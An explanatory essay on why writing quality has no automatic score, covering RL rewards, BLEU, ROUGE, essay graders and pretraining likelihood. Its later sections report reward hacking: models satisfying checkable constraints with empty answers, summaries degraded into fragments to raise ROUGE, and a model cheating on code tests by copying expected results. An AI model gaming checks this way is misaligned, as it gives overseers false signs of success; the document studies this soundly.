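# Why natural language has no automatic score, and how predicting human text stands in for one

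## What it would take to score text by machine

A large language model is the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the program processes a very large body of existing human text and adjusts itself to predict what comes next, and nobody grades its writing. Developers later train it to give answers that people want, partly by scoring its outputs. Scoring comes later because no known program can reliably determine how good a letter, an explanation or a story is, whereas a program can determine who won a game of Go. In an essay on why language models need training by score, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote that for language tasks "it is hard to come up with an automatic scorer".

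### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a nursery rhyme as an example. After "Mary had a little", a person expects "lamb", so a good model gives "lamb" a high probability. Lecture slides from Stanford describe how a model writes longer text. It computes the probabilities for the next token from everything written so far, draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model can draw a less probable token, and always taking the most probable one tends to make the text formulaic.

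A whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ therefore has a probability too, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", which is what researchers call a system when they treat it as choosing actions, in this case tokens.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an output, something assigns that output a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The aim is to raise the average reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an output sampled from the model's policy $\pi$.

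*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training on maths questions with known answers. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program compares each final result with the known one. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0 (ignoring a small extra reward for layout). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the rewards for that question have no effect on the model.

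This recipe is the same wherever $r$ comes from. But $r$ is its only information about what anyone wants, so the model will learn a mistake in $r$ as readily as anything else.

### Three tasks and five conditions

Someone might want a machine to win a game of Go, multiply 17 by 23, or write a note to a bereaved colleague.

In Go, the reward comes from the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a program that began with random play and knew only the rules of Go, chess and shogi. It played against itself, and the rules determined its score at the end of each game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Within 24 hours it played all three games better than any human. For the multiplication, the reward comes from an answer key, which gives a point for 391 and none for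 any other answer. The note has no such rules or answer key. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made the general point that everyday tasks such as answering emails "do not come readily equipped with a reward function". The aim of such tasks is available only indirectly, through what the user intends.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of verifying a solution. He lists five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and many solutions are easy to rank by quality.

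| Condition | Game of Go | 17 × 23 | Note to a bereaved colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | The rules fix the winner | 391 | People who know the colleague may disagree |
| Fast checking | A program evaluates the final board | A program compares two numbers | A reader needs perhaps half a minute, and the effect on the colleague shows later or never |
| Checking at scale | Thousands of games in parallel | Millions of answers in parallel | Every note needs a reader |
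| Low noise | Exact for the game, loose for any one move | Exact | Two readers can differ, and so can one reader on two days |
| Graded reward | Win or loss; many games give a win rate | Right or wrong; many tries give a success rate | People can rank notes, with no common scale |

Go and the multiplication meet the first four conditions. The grading condition is harder for them to meet, because a single result is all or nothing. Wei's remedy is to average over many attempts, which is also why the group of 16 answers is useful. Scoring only wins and losses still causes problems. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) points out that AlphaZero gains nothing by winning by more points, so once it is comfortably ahead in Go, it often plays moves that look clearly poor to a person, and sometimes it loses its lead.

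Of the three tasks, only the condolence note has quality that naturally comes in degrees. Its problems are in the other rows, of which scale is probably the most underrated. In DeepSeek's main experiment, each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored answers. A person who spent 30 seconds reading each of 5.3 million condolence notes would need some 44,000 hours, or roughly 22 years of full-time work, for one training run.

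This also partly reconciles two claims that seem to conflict. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it, while Wei observes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. For the note, Leike and colleagues are surely right, since reading one is less work than writing one. But judging has to be far easier than writing to be practical for RL, which needs a judgement for every attempt the model makes.

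Doing some work in advance can sometimes make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are the answer key for a competition maths problem and a set of tests for a piece of code. Someone does the hard part once, and every later check is trivial. For the note, the obvious equivalent is a reference text, a good note written by a person that a program compares with the model's attempt. Whether this works depends on how closely good notes resemble one another.

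### Why the note resists scoring

Good texts written for the same purpose may hardly resemble one another. Even a translation, whose meaning is set by the source sentence, can be worded in a great many ways. For *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) gave annotators a tool for combining alternative phrasings and asked them to build up the correct English translations of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, with an average length of 24 words. The annotators' pooled work gave a median of about 210 billion translations per Arabic sentence and 850 billion per Chinese sentence, though some were ungrammatical. The collections still missed translations that human translators had produced independently. Turning one of those into the nearest translation in the collection took edits equal, on average, to 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. A condolence note has no source sentence,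 so the set of good ones must be larger still. A score that counts the words shared with one reference text, or with four, compares the attempt with a tiny fraction of that set.

(This is a problem for scoring, and it carries over less well to learning by example. Goldberg considered the argument that imitation is a bad way to train because it punishes equally valid wordings, and he found it intuitive but not very convincing, given how well imitation works in practice.)

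A score would also have to account for who reads the text and who sent it. A line about heaven can comfort one colleague and offend another, and a sentence that seems warm from a friend may seem presumptuous from a manager. A program that receives only the text lacks the information to judge this. Adding a description of the colleague helps only as far as the person asking can put the relevant facts into words, and often they can't. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on training models with human feedback, attributes many hard-to-specify problems to "the often inexpressible nature of an individual's preferences".

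Apart from taste, a score would have to account for truth, which also depends on things outside the text. "Your mother told me last spring how proud she was of you" is a good sentence only if the conversation took place, and the wording can't show whether it did. How much this matters depends on the task. Goldberg sorts requests to a language model into those that come with a text to work from (summarise this report), those that call on the model's own knowledge (what commonly causes flu?) and those that ask for something creative. A summary can be checked against the report, but an answer about flu has to be checked against a reliable source of facts about the world. Some claims are quick to write but take years to test, such as Wei's example of a newly invented diet of bison and broccoli.

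Finally, small edits can reverse the meaning. "He did not suffer" and "He did suffer" differ by one short word. Making the scorer strict about short words would mostly penalize harmless changes. Many of the edits that separated Dreyer and Marcu's human translations from their collections involved words such as "the" and "of" that were optional in context. Distance in wording is therefore a poor guide to distance in meaning, since two excellent notes can share almost no wording and a kind note can match a cruel one nearly word for word.

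None of this proves that a scorer is impossible. In remarks reported by The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared Go with language tasks and asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke, but he allowed that progress towards one was possible in principle. Goldberg thought in 2023 that this might already be changing, because a language model trained for the purpose can judge fairly reliably whether two texts mean the same thing. Such a model makes its own errors, though, and it is not a mechanical scorer, meaning a fixed program that rates text without relying on a person or a trained model. Open-ended writing still has no verifier of the kind used for maths and code, according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty to the lack of an unambiguous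 right answer.

### What a program can check in a text

A program can still check many things about a text. It can look up each word in a dictionary, count the words, confirm that a letter has a greeting and a signature, and compare a quoted date or figure with a trusted source. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, collected 58 requirements of this kind, each with a function in the programming language Python that checks it. They include counts, formats, copying passages from the prompt, and unusual ones such as writing two statements for every question.

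Adding up many of these checks still doesn't measure quality. Suppose a program gives full marks to any note that has 60 to 100 words, no spelling mistakes, the name of the dead man and the word "sorry". A note about his unpaid parking fines could meet all four conditions. One can add a check against parking fines, but there are endless other ways to write a bad note, and each check tests for a feature that good notes usually have, not for what makes them good. A very good note might also fail the length check because it is only eleven words long.

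RL searches for whatever scores well, so it can exploit gaps that a person writing in good faith would not. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards from their checks, and its score on the 58 requirements, none of which appeared in training, rose from 25.5 to 44.6. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the general quality of chat answers, the same model fell from 33.5 to 21.3. They describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight, which seems understated for a loss of more than a third. The damage was concentrated on tasks where no program could check the answer, while the model's score on school maths problems barely changed.

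Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same pattern across five model set-ups. Training on checkable requirements raised the average share that the models satisfied from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the average quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. A language model gave the quality marks, so the exact size of the fall depends on how reliable its marking is. The problem is clear without those marks in the paper's plainest example. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantive explanation, but when the same request also required exactly five numbers in the answer, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the checking program counted this as a complete success.

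Jiang and colleagues are more hopeful about scoring text by adding up scores for its parts. They check content against keywords from a reference answer, check style separately, and report better results than imitation training on ten times as much data. But a language model performs the style checks, and somebody has to supply a reference answer for every prompt, so the method relies on judgement for the work a fixed program can't do.

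### The present order of training

Developers of language models work around this gap by starting with pretraining, which doesn't require anyone to judge the writing, because a program can check each prediction against the next word of the existing text. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Goldberg notes that, given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both occur in human text.

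The next stage is imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. People collect requests with answers they consider good, and the model continues its next-token training on these pairs. The last stage is RL. The reward comes from an answer key or a set of tests where the task allows one, and otherwise from a reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings. Lambert gives the same sequence in *Lecture 3* of his course on the subject, and *DeepSeek-R1* calls imitation followed by RL the widely adopted framework.

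The order is a convention, and developers do depart from it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, with rewards from answer keys and tests. The model became very good at competition maths, but it did poorly at writing tasks, and its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable reward, it used examples prepared with human annotators and ran RL for only a few hundred steps.

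## Automatic scores for text and what happened when models were trained on them

A program can compare a text with a human reference almost instantly. Translation researchers have relied on such comparisons since 2001, when a team at IBM invented a score called BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy). The team assumed that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. BLEU and similar scores are probably the closest thing to an automatic scorer for text that has been widely used. Researchers mostly used them to compare finished systems, but in the mid-2010s several groups also tried them as rewards for training neural networks.

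### How BLEU works

Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe for children" and a machine produces "the drug is not safe for children". BLEU compares n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. For each n, it counts how many of the machine's n-grams also occur in the reference and divides by the number of n-grams the machine produced. The result is the precision $p_n$. Here $p_1$ is 6/7 for single words, $p_2$ is 4/6 for pairs ("is not" and "not safe" don't match), and $p_3$ is 2/5 for triples.

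A rule called clipping lets an n-gram count at most as many times as it appears in the reference. Without clipping, the output "safe safe safe safe safe safe" would have perfect word precision, because "safe" appears in the reference. It appears there only once, so with clipping only one of the six words counts and the precision is 1/6.

The program then takes the geometric mean of the precisions:

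$$\sqrt[3]{\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}}\approx 0.61$$

A geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero, so an output needs at least one match at every length to score above zero.

Precision alone would favour very short outputs. Every n-gram in "the drug is" occurs in the reference, so its three precisions are all 1. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length $c$ of the output and the length $r$ of the reference. It equals 1 when the output is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ when it is shorter. For "the drug is", with $c=3$ and $r=6$, the penalty is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The whole score, with n-grams up to length $N$, is

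$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n\Big)$$

The machine's sentence is longer than the reference, so it keeps its 0.61 although it has the opposite meaning. "Kids can take this medicine without harm" has roughly the right meaning but shares no word with the reference, so it scores 0. A third candidate, "the drug is safe", is correct but incomplete. It has perfect precisions and a brevity penalty of $e^{-0.5}$, which also comes to 0.61. (To three decimals it is 0.607, slightly below the 0.611 of the sentence with the opposite meaning.)

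This example is a little unfair to BLEU, because the usual version counts n-grams up to length four. No run of four words in the machine's sentence occurs in the reference, so the usual version would give it 0. But replacing "not" with "very" leaves every count the same, so "the drug is very safe for children" would also get 0. A better defence is that BLEU is meant to score a whole test set. The program adds up the matches from all the sentences before computing the precisions, so a zero in one sentence matters little. BLEU's inventors also intended several references for each sentence, though in practice people usually supply one.

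### ROUGE, METEOR and learned metrics

ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, instead measures how much of the reference appears in the output. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

METEOR, another score for translations, first matches words in the two texts that are identical, share a stem, or are listed as synonyms. It then combines precision with recall (the share of the reference's words that were matched), giving recall nine times the weight, and lowers the score when the matches are scattered in many pieces.

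The three candidate translations receive the following scores. The METEOR column uses the original formula and assumes that the synonym list pairs "kids" with "children" and nothing else.

| Candidate | BLEU (n-grams up to three) | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drug is not safe for children | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| the drug is safe | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| kids can take this medicine without harm | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

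All three scores rank the sentence with the opposite meaning first and the paraphrase last. METEOR's synonym matching helps very little here, because the paraphrase differs from the reference in its whole construction.

Later scores replace words with vectors, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that words with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore, from 2019, takes its vectors from a pretrained network called BERT, which gives each word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. The program pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities, so "kids" gets credit for matching "children" without a synonym list. COMET, from 2020, is a network trained on human ratings of translations to predict a rating from the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference. It therefore closely resembles the reward models used for chatbots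 and is no longer a mechanical scorer.

### How well the scores track human ratings

To test a score, researchers collect outputs from several systems, ask people to rate them, and compute the correlation between the ratings and the scores. A correlation of 1 means the two agree perfectly, and 0 means no relation. The correlation depends heavily on whether they compare whole systems or single sentences. In early tests on translations, METEOR correlated with human judgement at up to 0.964 across whole test sets, compared with 0.817 for BLEU on the same data. For single sentences, METEOR's highest correlation was 0.403.

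Much of that difference comes from averaging. A score may be far too low for one sentence because the translator chose unusual words, and far too high for the next. If such errors are independent, the typical error in an average over 1,000 sentences is about 32 times smaller than the typical error for one sentence. Averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs in the same direction, such as a bias towards systems whose wording resembles the references.

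Conversation is harder to score than translation because, like the condolence note, it has no source sentence to limit the good answers. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. The recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as sensible but has a BLEU score of 0.

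For their main test, Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers from a university computer science department to rate replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the conversation. Each volunteer rated 100 replies to casual conversations on Twitter and 100 to technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system. Each set had five replies to each of 20 conversations: one picked at random from elsewhere, three from different chatbots and one written by a person for the purpose. After excluding two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with everyone else's, they computed rank correlations, which measure how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of the replies.

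| Compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, n-grams up to two | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, n-grams up to four | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic scores had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. The last row shows that people agreed closely about which replies were good, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low figures above it.

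Even the 0.36 for BLEU on Twitter looks fragile, because it fell to 0.20 when Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the", which hardly affect meaning. The word vectors caused other problems. In one conversation a person says they have never felt sadder, and a reply reads "i 'm just so happy for you". The vector-based scores for this reply were high, probably because the vector for "happy" is close to the one for "welcome", a word in the recorded reply. The study is small, with 100 replies per domain and one reference for each, and its vector-based scores are simpler than BERTScore. Its conclusion about matching words in open conversation still seems safe, because the scores agreed with people's ratings far less than those ratings agreed with each other.

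The main test of automatic translation scores is an annual contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers collect the outputs of many translation systems and have people judge them, and the competing scorers are meant to reproduce those judgements. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) analyses data from the 2023 and 2024 contests, in which annotators judged each translation by marking its errors. The three language pairs from 2024 each had 21 to 26 systems and 722 to 998 text segments.

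*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole systems in the 2025 contest, while older scorers that compare a translation with a reference did better on single segments. It also lists the variety of languages and locating the errors in a translation as major remaining difficulties. WMT's 2026 contest emphasized judging translations in context (WMT, 2026). *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, cites the findings from that contest, which are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

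Automatic scoring of translation has improved a good deal since BLEU, mainly by using networks that learned from human judgements or from large amounts of text. The scores are still better at ranking systems than at judging a single text. This matters for training because RL needs a reward for each output.

### Essay graders and BABEL

Schools and testing companies have long used programs to mark essays. These programs have no reference text to compare an essay with, since every student writes something different. A typical program measures features such as length, grammatical errors, range of vocabulary and paragraph structure. Its developers weight the features so that the total matches, as closely as possible, the marks human graders gave a sample of student essays.

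Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built BABEL (the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language generator) with a group of students to show what automated essay graders don't measure. Given up to three keywords, BABEL produces a meaningless essay of long, grammatical sentences with rare words and connecting phrases. Automated graders gave these essays high marks.

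The graders are easier to defend when they score student essays, because most students probably don't write like BABEL. Among essays by people who are trying to answer the question, a rich vocabulary and well-developed paragraphs tend to go with better thinking. But RL on such a score would produce a model whose vocabulary and paragraph development no longer go with better thinking.

### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

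Researchers had two good reasons to try training on automatic scores. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called the first exposure bias. During training, a next-word prediction model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but when it writes, it predicts from its own words, so one mistake can lead to more. The second reason is that the training rewards predicting single words, while the researchers evaluated whole outputs with BLEU or ROUGE.

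Ordinary training could not fix the second mismatch directly. It relies on computing how a tiny change in the model's internal numbers would change the score, but BLEU counts matching words, so it changes in jumps. RL avoids this problem because it only needs the score of an output the model has already written.

Ranzato and colleagues first tried the simplest version, RL on a model with random weights, but it did not converge in a reasonable time. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words, a random model almost never writes anything that earns a useful reward. They therefore started from a model already trained on likelihood. They measured a model's uncertainty by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words it is choosing among at each step. On one of their datasets, a good model had a perplexity of 50, compared with about 10,000 for a random one.

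Their method, MIXER, then brought in RL gradually. At first the model trained on likelihood for all but the last two or three words of each sentence, and on the reward for those final words. The part trained on the reward grew in stages until it covered the whole sentence. Compared with likelihood training alone, MIXER raised the average BLEU score for German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, ROUGE-2 for headline writing from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU for image captions from 27.8 to 29.16.

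These gains are in the same scores that served as rewards, and the paper's main results include no human ratings. One comparison in it gives reason for doubt. On headlines, the likelihood model had a BLEU score of 8.16, and MIXER with BLEU as its reward raised this to 9.32. With ROUGE as the reward, BLEU fell to 5.80, well below where it started. If training on ROUGE had simply made the headlines better, one would expect some of the improvement to show up in BLEU, which after all compares the output with the same reference. (The reverse case was milder: training on BLEU gave a ROUGE score of 15.1, better than likelihood alone but below the 16.22 from training on ROUGE itself.)

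Google's researchers did include human ratings a year later. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network for the company's translation service, trained on likelihood until it stopped improving and then refined with RL. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the reward was a variant called GLEU, which is the smaller of precision and recall over all n-grams of one to four tokens. For "the drug is not safe for children", GLEU is 12/22, or 0.55. The RL stage also kept a small likelihood term for stability.

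The researchers then asked people fluent in both languages to rate English–French translations from 0 to 6. The test used 500 examples, with four versions of each shown side by side. Each of the two neural systems in the comparison combined eight networks.

| System | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
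| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Between the older system and the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. RL added another 0.81 BLEU points, which at the same rate should have raised the human rating by about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. The paper offers three possible reasons: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU differs from quality as people perceive it. A drop of 0.02 is surely noise, and 500 examples may not be enough to rule out a small real gain. On English–German, RL barely changed even BLEU, which fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for single networks on the test set. Because RL had not improved the human ratings, the researchers left it out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger translation data.

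Training on an automatic score visibly damaged summarisation. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compares training a model to summarise news articles on likelihood, on ROUGE-L as a reward, and on a weighted sum of the two. In the reward-based training, the model wrote two summaries of each article, one by sampling words and one by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other, and less probable if it scored lower. Human raters then judged summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

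| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest score and the worst summaries. One article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had been unable to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The model's summary opens with two good sentences and continues "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." It ends in a string of single words and full stops. This summary's ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, against 41.58 for the one from the likelihood model. The human summary contained a sentence about Lewis Hamilton out-qualifying and finishing ahead of Rosberg, so the fragments raised the score by matching it, and the broken grammar and wrong driver did little to lower it. The researchers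 had also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but those summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

Other researchers heeded the warning. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) leaves the pure-RL model out of its score comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that using ROUGE as both reward and evaluation probably amplifies ROUGE's flaws, while the model loses what it had learned from likelihood. That would also explain why the combined training succeeded, since its likelihood term continued to favour normal sentences. The combined model's summaries were rated slightly higher than the likelihood model's, but a difference of 0.28 in readability on 100 articles is weak evidence.

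### What the reward contributed

The gains in BLEU may not have come from the information in the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English model with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

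A constant reward contains no information about translation, but training with it still changes the model. Suppose the model gives "house" a probability of 0.9 and "home" 0.1. In this form of RL, each step raises the probability of the sampled word in proportion to the reward. "House" is sampled nine times out of ten and gets a small increase each time. The increase for "home" is nine times as large when it is sampled, so on average the two effects cancel. But a translation model meets the same context only a few times in training. In most contexts the rare word is never sampled, so the word that was already most probable becomes more probable.

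Choshen and colleagues call the result peakiness, meaning that the model puts more of its probability on its top choices. They measured it with entropy, which is lower when the model is less uncertain, and found that average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82 during training on the BLEU reward. Peakiness alone can raise BLEU, because the model picks odd words less often. A developer could get much the same effect without any RL by adjusting how the finished model samples.

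They also simulated how long RL would take to teach the model a better word. Training could move the right word to first place if it began as the model's second choice, but 100,000 steps were not enough if it began third or fourth. When the real translation model didn't rank the right word first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time. By this account, RL could do little more than improve a model that was already nearly right.

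Their experiments used one small model and one set of training choices, and the total gain was under half a BLEU point. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) repeated the investigation with a wider range of settings and disputed the conclusion, finding that the reward did matter when the model sampled more varied outputs and the rewards were suitably scaled. So it probably isn't true in general that translation models learn nothing from the reward in RL. The control experiment is still a good reason not to treat a rise in BLEU after RL as proof that the model learned something about translating from the reward.

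### Why a useful score can fail as a target

A score with a moderate correlation with quality can be quite useful for choosing among texts that already exist. In the simplest statistical model, score and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, so a text that scores two standard deviations above average has an expected quality $2\rho$ standard deviations above average. Liu and colleagues found a linear correlation of 0.39 between human ratings of Twitter replies and BLEU with n-grams up to two. Under this model, a reply with a BLEU score two standard deviations above average would have an expected human rating about 0.8 standard deviations above average, which is less than half as far above average as its score.

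The rest of the increase in score is error, meaning that it comes from features that raise the score without making the text better. Choosing the highest-scoring of several finished outputs also favours such features, even when no model is trained on the score. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the translation systems in that year's contest automatically and warned that the ranking might be biased. Some systems generate several candidate translations and submit the one with the best automatic score, which gives them an advantage in an automatic ranking whether or not their translations are better. The official ranking is therefore based on human evaluation.

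RL also changes which texts the model writes. The correlation $\rho$ describes a particular collection of texts, such as replies by people and ordinary chatbots, or essays by students who want to pass. Once training has made some unusual kind of high-scoring text common, the old correlation no longer applies. For example, testing ROUGE on normal summaries would not have shown how it scores a list of broken phrases, because normal systems didn't write them. Training on a score can therefore be harmful, whereas picking from a fixed collection would at worst have been of little use.

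The further training moves a model from the texts on which people tested the score, the more harm it does. Google's system stayed close to those texts and its ratings hardly changed, while the summariser trained on ROUGE alone moved further and its summaries became unreadable. A likelihood term limits this movement and prevented the damage in the summarisation experiment, but it can't add information about quality that the score lacks.

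### Code and its tests

Most of these difficulties don't seem to apply to computer code. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Two programs that share no lines can both pass, so tests don't have BLEU's problem with paraphrase.

Tests cover only some inputs, however. Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and tests it on the lists 3, 1, 2 and 5, 4. A function that returns the first number passes both tests. Tests can also fail a correct function, for example by requiring a particular error message for an empty list when the developer never specified one. RL makes the wrong solution more probable in the first case and the correct one less probable in the second.

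Such problems also affect the benchmarks that developers use to measure leading models. SWE-bench Pro, for example, consists of programming tasks taken from real software projects, with tests that check whether a model has solved each one. OpenAI audited it in July 2026 and found that these tests could give wrong results.

A model can also pass a test suite by cheating, such as by finding the expected results and copying them into its program. The evaluator then has to decide how to count the attempt. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how one counts the runs in which the model cheated. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 tasks out of 100, and cheats on 20 of those 60, its success rate is 60% when cheating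 counts as success and 40% when it counts as failure. Leaving out the 20 runs gives 40 out of 80, or 50%.

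## How corpus likelihood scores a model without judging its writing

BLEU, essay graders and test suites all rate something a machine has produced. In pretraining, a program instead measures how much probability the model gives to each successive word of a text that a person has written, and the model produces no text of its own. The person's text already shows which word comes next, so the program doesn't need to judge whether the writing is any good.

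This score, the corpus likelihood, is the probability that a model gives to a body of existing human text. It easily meets most of Jason Wei's conditions for tasks that are easy to check. Everyone can agree on which word comes next in the text, and checking the model means looking up one number. The score is graded, since a probability of 0.4 for the right word is better than 0.3. The checks are also plentiful. For *Diversity or Precision?* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues pretrained experimental models on 500 billion tokens, and nearly every token supplied a scored prediction. That is roughly 94,000 times the 5.3 million answers scored in DeepSeek's main RL experiment.

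### One training step

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "I am so sorry for your loss", each word is one token, and the model starts from "I". The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Actual next token | Model's probability for it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | am | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I am | so | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I am so | sorry | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I am so sorry | for | 0.40 | 0.92 |
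| I am so sorry for | your | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I am so sorry for your | loss | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Halving $p$ adds 0.69 nats.

The model handles all six rows at once. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows how nanoGPT, a small public program for training language models, does this. The program gives the model a stretch of text and uses the same text, shifted by one token, as the list of right answers. At each position the model can use only the tokens up to that point. Those tokens always come from the human text, so even if the model gives a high probability to "very" after "I am", the next row still starts from "I am so".

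The six losses add up to 6.21 and average 1.04. Perplexity, the measure of uncertainty that Ranzato and colleagues used, is the exponential of the average loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{1.04} \approx 2.8$$

A model that chose evenly among 2.8 words at every step would have the same average loss.

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict but a text contains fewer of them. To compare models with different vocabularies, researchers often divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. The six words in the example take up 26 bytes, including spaces, so the loss is 0.24 nats per byte.

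The program then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The last layer of the network gives each token in the vocabulary a number $z_i$, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the actual next token is $y$, the loss is $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each logit on the loss, is

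$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

The last term is 1 for the actual token and 0 for all the others. The gradient is therefore the prediction minus the observation.

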